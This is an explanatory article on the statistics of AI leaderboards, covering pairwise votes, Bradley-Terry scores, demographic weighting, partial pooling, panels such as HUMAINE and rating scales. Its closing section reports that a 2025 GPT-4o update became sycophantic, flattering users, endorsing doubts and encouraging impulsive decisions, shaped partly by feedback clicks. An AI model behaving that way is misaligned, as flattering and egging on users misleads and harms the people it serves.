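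These five pairs are the extremes of a long list, so luck probably contributed. If two models were equally good in every language, small samples alone would produce opposite majorities about half the time. Khalaf and colleagues provide better evidence, using votes they had held back. They compared two ways of choosing a mixture of models, one aimed at the whole electorate and the other at the language group it served worst. The first method chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second chose several models and did better in the worst-served group on the held-back votes, which would be unlikely if the differences between languages were only noise.

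Moondra and colleagues argue that the overall ranking is largely misleading. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out because another vote on the same pair went the other way. But votes can cancel at this rate even without groups of voters whose tastes conflict. If everyone has the same 60% chance of preferring A to B, 40 of every 100 votes go to B and cancel 40 of A's, so 80% of the votes cancel.

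They also found that scores spread out far more within single languages than overall, and interpret this as agreement within each language. But some of their groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models, and plain maximum likelihood can give enormous gaps between scores when data are so sparse. Random groups of votes showed much smaller spreads, which supports a real effect of language if the random groups were just as small.

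*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranks the models separately for each of 115 active Arena users. The average correlation between these personal rankings and the overall ranking was only 0.043. This is weak evidence that users disagree, because one person's votes are too few to rank dozens of models reliably. Even if all 115 users had identical tastes, noise would push the correlation toward zero.

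Differences between voters might also help explain why votes between related models are more one-sided than the models' scores predict, but Bakshi and colleagues point out that Arena's data can't be used to separate this effect from that of similar answers.

### Why one fit needn't give the average opinion

When tastes differ, the meaning of a single score is unclear even if the voters are perfectly representative. If every pair of models meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks them by their average share of wins against the others. Suppose model A beats both B and C in 51% of votes, and B beats C in 90%. B's average share is 69.5% and A's is 51%, so B ranks first even though a majority prefers A to each of the others.

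Another possible target is average utility, meaning how much people value each model's answers, averaged over people and tasks. Votes can give the wrong order here too, because a vote doesn't record how strongly someone prefers an answer. Suppose that 20% of people favour A by 4 logits, so they choose it 98% of the time, and 80% favour B by 0.8 logits, so they choose A 31% of the time. The average difference in utility favours A:

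0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16

But A wins only

0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 31% = 44%

of the votes. With one vote per person, this population looks exactly like one in which everybody has a 44% chance of choosing A, and in that population B has the higher average utility. No number of additional voters can distinguish the two.

Asking the same people again can distinguish a divided population from one in which everybody is alike. If each person compares A and B twice on the same task, A wins both times for 27% of people in the divided population, but for only 20% if everybody is alike. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repetitions it takes to recover the full ranking by average utility. The number depends on Δ, the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. A simple method, which estimates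 each person's preference and averages the results, needs a number of repetitions proportional to at least 1/Δ². Better methods need a number proportional to log(1/Δ), and they prove that no method can improve on this rate. With these better methods, halving Δ adds a fixed number of repetitions instead of quadrupling them.

One of their methods sets the number of repetitions at random for each person and task. In their main simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 on average, though a few cases needed many more. However, the repetitions must be independent of one another and involve the same person, task and two models. Arena draws new models after every vote, so the visitors whom Dunlap and colleagues saw repeating a prompt were mostly comparing different pairs.

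Average utility may not be the right target, since it lets a few people with strong preferences outweigh many with mild ones. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) takes a different approach, based on a hypothetical user who tries the top three models on a list to find one they like. By this standard, three similar models that all suit the majority make a poor top three, and a list that fairly represents the voters should have room for a model that suits a large minority.

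### Can a leaderboard just describe its own users?

Arena's scores have a good defence that doesn't require its voters to resemble anyone else. In its FAQ, Arena describes its leaderboards as "grounded in community judgment". If the target population is the people who vote on Arena, asking their usual questions, the technical users in the example above cause no bias. A score of 57% is then the right forecast for the next vote between A and B. That forecast is useful to a programmer who works much as these voters do, just as BoardGameGeek's list is useful to someone who already likes complicated games.

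But Arena's FAQ also claims that "the more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes". More votes do make the scores more reliable, but they make them more representative only if they bring the mix of voters or prompts closer to that of the target population. Angelopoulos compares voting on Arena to democracy and calls it "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". An election also counts only those who turn out, but it defines in advance who may vote and gives each voter one vote. On Arena, anyone who visits the site can vote, and frequent visitors can vote many times.

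## Can weighting the voters make a preference score representative?

An arena that knew which of its voters were technical users could correct for having too many of them by multiplying each group's result by its share of the target population. In the earlier example, this gives model A 49.5% instead of 57%. Pollsters call this method post-stratification:

estimate = sum over groups of (group's share of the target population × group's result)

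Weighting removes the bias if the voters in each group are typical of that group and every group casts enough votes for the site to measure its result. Groups that rarely vote are a problem because weighting gives their few votes a lot of influence.

### Forty votes from older people

Suppose that models A and B have met 2,000 times. People under 55 cast 1,960 of the votes and chose A in 55% of them. People aged 55 and over cast only 40 and chose A in 35%. If older people make up 30% of the target population, A's weighted share is

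0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 35% = 49%

so B is slightly ahead, although A won 54.6% of the votes. Each older person's vote now counts as much as 21 votes from younger people. The 35% has a typical error of 7.5 percentage points, and these 40 votes cause about nine tenths of the variance in the weighted result.

The remedy is partial pooling, which means shrinking each group's result toward a common value before weighting it. If the prior mean is 55% and the prior strength is 60 votes, the older group's share becomes

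(40 × 35% + 60 × 55%) / (40 + 60) = 47%

and A's weighted share becomes 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 47%, or 52.6%. A is ahead again. The order of the two models therefore depends on the prior strength, and 60 votes is right only if the true shares of different groups typically lie about 6 percentage points from the common value. With many groups, a site can estimate this spread from the votes, as Efron and Morris did for baseball players.

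Partial pooling also brings back some of the selection bias that weighting was meant to remove. If older people actually choose A 35% of the time, 40 votes from them will on average give a pooled share of 47%, 12 points too high. With 400 votes from older people, the pooled share would be 37.6%, and with 4,000 it would be 35.3%. More votes reduce selection bias here only because they come from the underrepresented group. Another 10,000 votes from younger people would not improve the older group's estimate.

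### A poll of Xbox players

Pollsters have known since 1936 that a huge sample can give a badly wrong result. That year the magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a mail-in survey and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon, who lost every state except Maine and Vermont to Franklin Roosevelt. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues set out to show that statistical adjustment could correct for the bias in such a sample.

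A poll on the Xbox gaming platform ran during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. Anyone on the platform could answer once a day, and 345,858 people gave 750,148 interviews. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney.

Before their first answer, respondents gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Combining all the categories produces 176,256 cells, or fewer than two respondents per cell on average, so a separate average for each cell would have been useless. Wang and colleagues instead used a multilevel regression. In simplified form,

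log-odds of supporting Obama = baseline + state's previous vote + adjustment for age + adjustment for sex + ...

with one adjustment for each of the eight characteristics. The adjustments for each characteristic come from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width the regression estimates from the data. This shrinks an adjustment toward zero when there is little evidence for it. An older woman in Wyoming gets an estimate even if nobody like her answered, because other respondents supply information about older people, women and Wyoming. The last step was to weight the cells by their shares of the electorate in exit polls from 2008.

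On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 percentage points from the result. The median error across the states and Washington, DC was 1.8 points. The estimate for women aged 65 and over, few of whom would be expected to answer a poll on a games console, was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll.

This is strong evidence that weighting can work, but the poll's respondents gave their party and previous vote, which predict the next vote far better than age or sex does. AI leaderboards lack such information. Adjusting for party and previous vote also helps correct for people whose decision to respond depends on their opinion. Gelman, who worked on the Xbox study, describes how a candidate's supporters become more likely to answer polls when the candidate is doing well, which makes small changes in opinion look like large swings.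 Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox data for party affiliation as well as demographics and found that little of the movement in the polls came from people changing their minds.

For AI models, the closest equivalent of party affiliation may be the assistant someone already uses. However, no population statistics are as suitable for weighting by assistant as exit polls are for weighting by party. A leaderboard also has no equivalent of an election result to check its estimate against.

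### A recruited panel instead of visitors

The most complete attempt to apply these methods to AI models is HUMAINE, a leaderboard run by Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, who all work for Prolific, describe a study in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models.

The study recruited similar numbers of people from 22 overlapping demographic groups, or strata: six by age, eight by ethnicity and eight by political affiliation. A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of them. Each stratum contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so no group was as thinly sampled as the older people in the example above.

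Participants chose a topic and talked to two unnamed models side by side. Every message went to both models, and nobody could vote before the third turn. They then picked a winner or a tie on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, trust and safety, and finally overall. They earned £9 an hour for a task that typically took 15 minutes. An AI model checked for careless messages, and participants who got three warnings had to leave the study. Fewer than 1.6% were removed this way.

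An algorithm chose the pairs within each stratum, favouring those whose outcome was hardest to predict. Each comparison covered five questions, so the 119,890 judgements amount to about 24,000 comparisons, or 1,700 per model. That is enough for a fairly precise overall score, but each stratum's tournament had only 130 to 190 comparisons per model.

### From a vote to a census-weighted score

HUMAINE's statistical model extends Bradley-Terry with ties and demographic effects. For each of the five questions, every AI model has a baseline skill, θ (theta), and an adjustment, u, for each demographic group. When a participant compares models A and B, A's advantage is

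η = (θ of A − θ of B) + (1/√3) × (sum of A's adjustments − sum of B's adjustments)

The sums run over the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The sum of three independent adjustments of similar size has √3 times the spread of one, and the factor 1/√3 cancels this increase.

The advantage η (eta) then determines the probability of each result:

chance that A wins = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

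chance of a tie = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

with the remaining probability going to B. The parameter ν (nu) measures how readily people call a tie. If two equal models tie 10% of the time, which was the overall rate for the question about the overall winner, ν is 0.22. For trust and safety, where 65% of comparisons were ties, it would be about 3.7.

Partial pooling enters through the adjustments:

u = (raw adjustment − mean raw adjustment over the groups) × τ

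The raw adjustments have a standard normal prior. Subtracting their mean makes a model's adjustments sum to zero across age groups, and likewise across ethnic and political groups. As in the formula for the best number of dummy votes, τ describes how much true values differ, here between groups. Each demographic characteristic and question has its own τ, which Prolific's *HUMAINE*, a post introducing the leaderboard, compares to a volume control. If age groups vote alike, the fitted τ for age is small and all the age adjustments shrink toward zero. They shrink less if the groups consistently disagree, because τ is then larger.

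An exponential prior with a mean of 1/12 also shrinks τ itself. If τ is 1/12, a typical adjustment changes a model's expected result against an equal rival by about 2 percentage points. The pull toward zero is then as strong as roughly 480 comparisons, so a group with 160 comparisons per model would keep a quarter of its measured deviation. The actual pull depends on the τ that the data support and is weaker where groups clearly differ.

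The baseline skills, by contrast, must sum to zero, which fixes the zero point of the scale but doesn't pull the AI models closer together. Petrova and colleagues specify no prior that would do so. With about 1,700 comparisons per model, such a prior would make little difference, and it would also make little difference on Arena.

The census enters in the last step:

population skill = θ + (1/√3) × (weighted average of age adjustments + the same for ethnicity + the same for politics)

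where the weights are each group's share of the population. From these skills, the leaderboard calculates how many points each model would expect from playing every other model once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

Suppose a model has adjustments of +0.15 for people under 35, 0 for those aged 35 to 54, and −0.15 for those aged 55 and over. Against a rival with the same baseline skill and no adjustments, it would get 54% of the points from participants under 35 and 46% from those aged 55 and over. If the three groups make up 28%, 32% and 40% of adults, the model's population skill is about 0.02 below its baseline, and its expected share of the points is 49.5%.

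Census weights can make very little difference to the overall score even when young and old people clearly disagree, because the groups' preferences largely cancel out. Weights probably matter more for ethnicity, since the study recruited similar numbers from each ethnic group and most people in both countries are White.

HUMAINE also averages the groups' strengths of preference and then calculates the chance of winning, whereas the Xbox study averaged the groups' predicted votes. The choice of method can change the winner if a small group has extreme preferences, as in the earlier example where average utility favoured A but most votes went to B. If the adjustments are as small as expected under HUMAINE's prior, the two methods should nearly agree.

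### Age divides people more than politics

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. That probability accounts for sampling error but assumes that the participants represent their groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro also topped the example leaderboard for Arena's ranking software, so a very different set of voters ranked it first too.

Below first place, the order depended on who was voting. Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a demographic group with its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places between age groups, 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, had some of the largest shifts:

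| Age group | Rank in the US | Rank in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 1 | 2 |
| 55 and over | 5 | 10 |

Older participants also called more ties, 12.5% compared with 9.7% among the youngest.

These shifts are easy to overrate, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a tiny change in preference can move a model several places. Petrova and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "insufficient", but Prolific, in a post based on an earlier snapshot of 27 models, found the demographic differences "not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings". The two statements are compatible if the reader mostly wants to know which model ranks first. Someone choosing a model for a service used mainly by pensioners has more reason to look at the age groups.

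The 28 models date from 2025. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reported results from the live leaderboard for 54 models on July 10. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released the day before, entered in 27th, 36th and 38th place. Each had about 1,100 comparisons, which Bhatia considered enough to place it in a tier but not to fix its exact rank. Terra, the highest-ranked of the three, had an average rank of 24 among US groups and 27 among UK groups. Early results also put Terra ahead of GPT-5.5 among Americans aged 18 to 34, though with a wide margin of error.

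### What the census weights leave alone

Weighting corrects only for differences between the groups a study measures. Suppose that frequent AI users choose model A 60% of the time and everyone else 45%, and that frequent users make up 70% of the panel in every age group but 40% of the population. The panel would choose A 55.5% of the time, while the population would choose it 51% of the time. Weighting by age leaves the figure at 55.5%, because frequent users are overrepresented equally in every age group. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out sex, education and social class, and familiarity with AI could easily matter as much as any of these.

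Panel members are also self-selected raters. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* describes them as "a representative pool of real people", but they signed up to do paid tasks online. A 70-year-old on such a panel is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age. Recruiting more 70-year-olds from the same panel would make the estimate for older people more precise, but it wouldn't make the panel's older members more typical.

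However, paying participants probably reduces one bias that affects Arena. Someone who has to vote to complete a paid task is less likely to leave without voting once an answer has solved their problem.

Dividing the participants into finer groups would make it more plausible that those in each group are typical of it, but would leave fewer votes per group. As a compromise, HUMAINE's model adds separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics, so it can't represent a preference that only older Conservatives have.

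Petrova and colleagues tested this simplification on tie rates. Among American participants, the separate effects of age and politics explained 93% of the variation in tie rates between combined groups. In the UK, the separate effects of politics and ethnicity explained only about half, and one combined group's tie rate was 8.5 percentage points from the prediction. Some of this mismatch is probably due to chance, since one of these groups had just 26 observations. Two groups can call ties equally often and still prefer opposite models, so the test doesn't show how well the separate effects predict which model wins.

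HUMAINE doesn't weight topics or tasks either. Petrova and colleagues classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking and only 2.4% as technical assistance. In Bhatia's larger set of 116,000 conversations from June 2026, technical assistance was still below 3%. By contrast, software and IT services accounted for a third of the votes on Arena's text leaderboard in November. Bhatia gives HUMAINE's mix of tasks as one reason GPT-5.6 ranked so low despite strong results in coding and security tests. Scores from a representative sample of people are a poor guide for a software company if those people ask everyday questions.

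Even for everyday use, the census may describe the wrong population. It counts someone who has never used an AI model as much as someone who uses one all day. That makes sense if the score is meant to represent all adults, but a score for current users would need weights based on who uses these products and how often.

Prolific sells access to a recruited panel, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such panels do better than open arenas. It has published the data, so others can try different weights or models. But no reanalysis can recover the opinions of people who would never join the panel. Checking whether their absence biases the scores would take a survey that recruits people at random and gets most of them to take part.

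### Could an anonymous arena do the same?

An arena needs data about its voters before it can weight them. *SEAL Showdown*, which the data company Scale AI launched in September 2025, comes closest to meeting this requirement among public arenas. It verifies its users and limits each person to one account. Scale AI can break its rankings down by country, education, profession, language and age.

These users are very different from the general population. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), 88.6% have a college degree, the median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. They aren't paid for their votes, but a product manager told Bloomberg that contributors see free access to expensive models as a perk. The overall ranking uses a Bradley-Terry model with corrections for style, and the report describes no population weights.

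Scale could add such weights, but they would make the scores less precise. If people aged 55 and over made up 35% of the target population, each of their votes would have to count 4.7 times and everyone else's 0.7 times. Assuming all age groups vote equally often, 10,000 weighted votes would be about as informative as 4,700 unweighted ones. Weighting by education as well would lower that number further.

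Arena could ask visitors their age, but unverified answers would encourage cheating. In the example with 40 older voters, a company's supporters could claim to be over 55 and make each of their votes count as much as 21 others. Partial pooling would reduce the advantage to about 8 to 1, but supporters would still have a strong incentive to lie.

Language is harder to fake, and Arena already records it. The site could estimate each model's strength in each language, shrink it toward the model's overall strength, and weight the languages by their shares of worldwide use. Without the shrinkage, the results can be implausible. Moondra and colleagues ranked models separately by language without it, and Grok 4, one of the top five models overall, came last of 52 among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic. In Italian creative writing, their method ranked Llama 4 Maverick above o3 even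 though no vote had compared the two.

Moondra and colleagues propose publishing several rankings instead of a weighted average. They report that five rankings together cover more than 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one ranking gives the actual winner a high enough probability. This standard is too easy to meet. Two rankings, one the reverse of the other, would together cover every decisive vote if the gaps between models were large enough, even if people had voted at random. High coverage therefore isn't evidence that voters fall into five groups with different tastes.

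A site that doesn't know the right weights can instead use Khalaf and colleagues' mixture of models, which is aimed at the worst-served language group. In Arena's data, this "robust lottery" picks Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick or Claude Opus 4, each with a set probability. The method protects minorities whatever their share of the population, but a small group with noisy results can strongly influence the outcome, so the method needs reliable group estimates at least as much as weighting does. A mixture is also little help to someone who wants to buy a single model.

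The mix of topics may be easier to correct than the mix of voters, because the arena has the text of every prompt. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) estimates how strong each model is on a given prompt. To build a leaderboard for a particular use, it averages the predicted win rates over a chosen set of prompts and fits one Bradley-Terry score per model to the averages. The prompts can come from a company's records or from one person's chat history.

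The choice of prompts can matter a lot. In the earlier example, GPT-4's lead over Llama 2 70B fell from 346 points to 85 because the mix of prompts shifted from programming games to film recommendations.

Correcting the mix of prompts may matter more than correcting the mix of voters. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) simulated both kinds of mismatch in DICES, a dataset of people's safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Changing the content moved the sample further from its target than changing the raters did. But the researchers chose the size of each change, so the result may not hold for Arena.

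A leaderboard built from one user's prompts still relies on other people's judgements of the answers. If Arena's visitors like long film recommendations and this user prefers short ones, matching the topics won't correct the score.

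## What changes when people rate one answer on a scale instead of comparing two?

Single-answer ratings, such as four stars out of five for a chatbot's reply, most closely resemble board game ratings. A site can average them without fitting a Bradley-Terry model, so the Bayesian average applies directly. But a rating also depends on the rater's habits, which matter much less when the same person compares two answers.

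### Thirty ratings on a five-point scale

The best prior strength is again σ²/τ², the variance of ratings for one model divided by the variance of true means between models. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) provides a realistic value for σ². It tabulates 3,608 ratings, from 1 to 5, that users gave their own conversations with a chatbot. The mean was 3.74, and the variance calculated from the counts is 1.94.

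To estimate τ², suppose ten established models have 200 ratings each and their averages have a variance of 0.10. Sampling error contributes 1.94/200, or about 0.01, to that variance, which leaves 0.09 for τ². The best prior strength is then 1.94/0.09, or about 22 dummy votes.

If a new model has 30 ratings averaging 4.3, and the average for all models is 3.7, its score is

(30 × 4.3 + 22 × 3.7) / (30 + 22) = 4.05

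The typical error falls from 0.25 for the plain mean to 0.19. The result depends on how much the models really differ. If τ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the best prior would be worth 8 votes and the score would be 4.17. If τ were 0.15, it would be worth 86 votes and the score would be 3.86.

### A harsh rater and a lenient one

Suppose that two people would rate two models as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
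|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 5 | 4 |
| Harsh rater | 3 | 2 |

If a harsh rater would give model A a 3 and model B a 2, and a lenient rater would give them a 5 and a 4, both prefer A by one point. But if the harsh rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, A averages 3 and B averages 4, so the worse model ranks first. Collecting more ratings from the same two people wouldn't help if each kept rating the same model, because the harsh rater would keep giving A a 3. In a pairwise vote, each person sees both answers, and both choose A.

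The reason is easy to see if we write each rating as a sum:

rating = model + rater + noise

The rater term is negative for a harsh rater and positive for a lenient one. When one person rates both models, the same term appears in both ratings, so subtracting one rating from the other leaves only some noise and the difference between the models.

A site can also estimate the rater terms and subtract them, but only if raters overlap across models. With just the harsh rater's 3 for A and the lenient rater's 4 for B, we can't tell whether A is worse or its rater is harsher. If the lenient rater also gives A a 5, we can work out that A is one point better than B and that the harsh rater is two points harsher than the lenient one. Noisy ratings require more overlap, but any two models still need a chain of shared raters between them, just as Bradley-Terry scores need a chain of comparisons. There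 is no such chain in a product where each user only ever sees one model.

If a site assigns models at random, harsh raters don't favour any model on average, but they still add noise, especially when a few people supply most of the ratings. Suppose raters' severity has a standard deviation of half a point and accounts for part of the total variance of 1.94. If three people give ten ratings each, the typical error of the average is 0.37, compared with 0.25 for 30 ratings from 30 different people. The three people's ratings are only as informative as 14 ratings from 14 different people, so the Bayesian average should count them as 14.

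Shrinkage is also useful for the rater terms. With the same variances, the prior on a rater's severity should count as much as (1.94 − 0.25)/0.25, or about 7, ratings. If someone's three ratings average a point below what the models usually get, that rater should be treated as only 0.3 points harsh.

Severity doesn't explain every difference between raters. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that rating criteria often allow several reasonable interpretations, so two careful people can give the same answer different scores.

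### Unequal steps and crowded tops

Averaging also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, prove that averaging can reverse a preference even if the steps are equal, because raters have to round.

Suppose a rater values answers on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole number. Model X always gives answers worth 3.9, which get a 4. Half of model Y's answers are worth 3.1 and also get a 4, and the other half are worth 4.1 and get a 5. X's answers are better on average (3.9 against 3.6), but Y gets the higher average rating (4.5 against 4.0). Rounding can reverse the order only when the true averages are less than a point apart, but most competing models are that close.

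Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also ran an experiment with 90 crowdworkers, who read stories by a human writer and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers expected each size to beat the next smaller one, the human to beat the smallest, and the human to tie with the largest. Average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 confirmed only two of these five expectations. When the same people estimated the chance that one system was a better writer than another, their answers confirmed all five.

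The ratings put the four model sizes in the expected order, but two of the three gaps weren't statistically significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky rule out a lack of data as the reason because they calculate that their tests would almost always detect gaps of the size they observed, but that is hard to reconcile with two of those gaps not being significant. The clearest failure is that the ratings put the human writer 0.39 points below the largest model, although this is a failure only if the two were correctly expected to tie.

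Ratings also bunch at the top. In the chatbot data, 44% of ratings were fives, and a user who has given a good conversation a five can't rate a better one higher. Dummy votes can't restore that difference, because the rater never recorded it.

An ordinal model handles unequal steps by treating the ratings as ordered categories instead of numbers. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a common version, the many-facet Rasch model, on ratings of summaries. Leaving out its term for the quality that people are rating, such as coherence, it is

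log(chance of the next higher category / chance of this one) = answer's quality − rater's severity − threshold

Each step on the scale has its own threshold, which the model estimates from the data. Suppose an answer has a quality of 2, and the threshold between 4 and 5 is 1.5. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 is then e¹ (about 2.7) times as likely to give a 5 as a 4. A harsh rater with a severity of 0.5 is equally likely to give either. A rating above a high threshold is strong evidence of quality, but a plain average counts every step as one point.

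The adjustment can change a ranking, but it needs care. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied a Rasch model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI models, from 1 to 7 on four qualities. T5 had the highest plain average of the AI models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

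Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked good only because their raters were lenient. But most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a harsh rater should have lowered every average by about the same amount. The researchers also fitted the Rasch model separately for each source, after failing to estimate a joint version. Separate fits compare a rater only with others who rated the same source, so they may not put all the sources on one scale. The new ranking is therefore weak evidence about which model was best. The raters did clearly differ, and one was unusually harsh and kept to the middle of the scale.

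Replacing people with AI raters doesn't remove the problem. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fitted Rasch models to hate speech ratings by nine AI models and found that the AI raters differed systematically from human raters in severity and in how they used the scale.

### What happens when people use both formats?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and pairwise votes on the same answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They converted the ratings into preferences, which matched the votes on only 41% of 500 pairs.

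Most disagreements between the two formats involved a tie. For 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the formats picked opposite winners for only 14%. When both picked a winner, they agreed about two thirds of the time. Ratings produced more ties than votes did (41% compared with 31%), as one would expect if scores bunch together. The pairs with conflicting verdicts also tended to be closer in quality, so much of the disagreement is probably noise.

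The format affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one AI scorer on ratings and another on pairwise votes, both produced by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used each scorer to pick the best of 64 answers. Human judges then compared the picked answers with those of an older OpenAI model. In pairwise votes, the vote-trained scorer's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained scorer's picks won 39.2%. When people rated the answers separately, the rating-trained scorer came out ahead by 0.7 points. With only 553 prompts, that gap is well within sampling error, so the ratings showed no clear difference between the two systems rather than a reversal of their order.

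Pairwise votes are noisy too, and whatever the format, raters can't agree with each other much more than they agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged 75 pairs of AI answers again in a later session and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time if they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% if they had called it "slightly better".

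*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison. The same three professional translators judged each translation in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, and picked the better of two without marking errors. The table gives the agreement between translators, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

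| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, picking the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Simply picking the better translation barely improved agreement, but it cost about a third less than marking errors. Seeing two translations together mainly made translators more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same mistake, translators marked it in both 27% of the time if they saw them separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. All three methods gave stable rankings of the translation systems, so the choice of format mattered less for the ranking than for individual judgements. (Song and colleagues had already rescaled the error scores to remove differences in severity, which probably made the single-translation method look better.)

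*MENLO* (2025) reports that AI judges, too, scored answers in 47 languages more accurately when they saw the answers in pairs, even though they had to score each one separately.

Comparing pairs had a larger advantage in Zhao, Lin and colleagues' *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which used Chinese paintings instead of AI outputs. Fifteen experts rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more when they were based on comparisons (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on ratings (0.697). The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but comparisons still had an advantage when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of each.

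### What pairs leave out

Pairwise votes don't record how good either answer is. If every model on Arena improved by the same amount, the scores would stay the same, whereas average ratings would rise. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to order the paintings, and used the ratings that experts agreed on to place that order on the scale from 1 to 5. The AI company Cohere also collects both kinds of judgement. According to *Command A* (2025), its annotators score each of two answers from 1 to 5 and then choose between them, and Cohere compares models by their win rates.

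PRISM is the largest of these datasets to use ratings of AI answers (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 AI models. Each person wrote an opening message, received up to four answers and rated each one by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The site recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so that people wouldn't try to match their earlier numbers.

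Kirk and colleagues chose a slider because it records how strongly people prefer an answer, and because ratings can be turned into rankings but not the other way round. They acknowledge that a slider is more demanding to use and that its ratings are harder to compare between people. Participants in PRISM rated many of the same models, with the average participant rating 14 of the 21. Even so, to rank the models, Kirk and colleagues converted the ratings into pairwise wins and treated small gaps as ties.

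Converting ratings to comparisons removes each rater's severity without estimating it. Someone who gives three answers 90, 80 and 60 produces the same three comparisons as someone who gives them 50, 30 and 10. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) used this conversion on eight clinicians' ratings of possible answers to psychiatric questions. They also gave each clinician a slope, which measures how sharply that person distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

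None of this corrects for who takes part. In PRISM, one model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Samples of 100 people also left the order of the top ten models very uncertain.

### Thumbs up, thumbs down

The most common rating of a single answer is probably a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chatbot. The Bayesian average also works for these ratings if the share of thumbs-up replaces the mean. If a typical model gets 80% thumbs-up, the variance of one click is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If models typically differ by 4 percentage points, the best prior has the weight of 0.16/0.04², or 100 clicks. A popular product could collect that many within minutes, so sampling error is rarely its problem.

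The larger problem is that people can ignore the buttons. Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied, and that satisfied users click 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 3%. Then only 57% of the clicks are thumbs-up. If a new version has a friendlier tone that makes satisfied users click 2% of the time, the share rises to 73%, even though still only 80% of users are satisfied.

Unlike Arena's voters, users of a product also often know which model they are using. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Each of its 162 participants used one of six AI models for three tasks, such as drafting a job application message. Before starting, each person read a page that either described their model correctly or presented it as a more advanced or weaker one.

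People who expected a more advanced model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but didn't close. The model's description had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people actually used.

Morabito and colleagues also found that people's opinions of the model changed according to whether it had met their expectations, not how good their work was. The evidence for this is weaker because an AI judge scored the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Such a noisy measure could hide a real effect of quality on opinion. The researchers extend their conclusion to public leaderboards, but it applies much less to blind votes than to ratings inside a product.

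### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users' clicks on the feedback buttons contributed to this behaviour.

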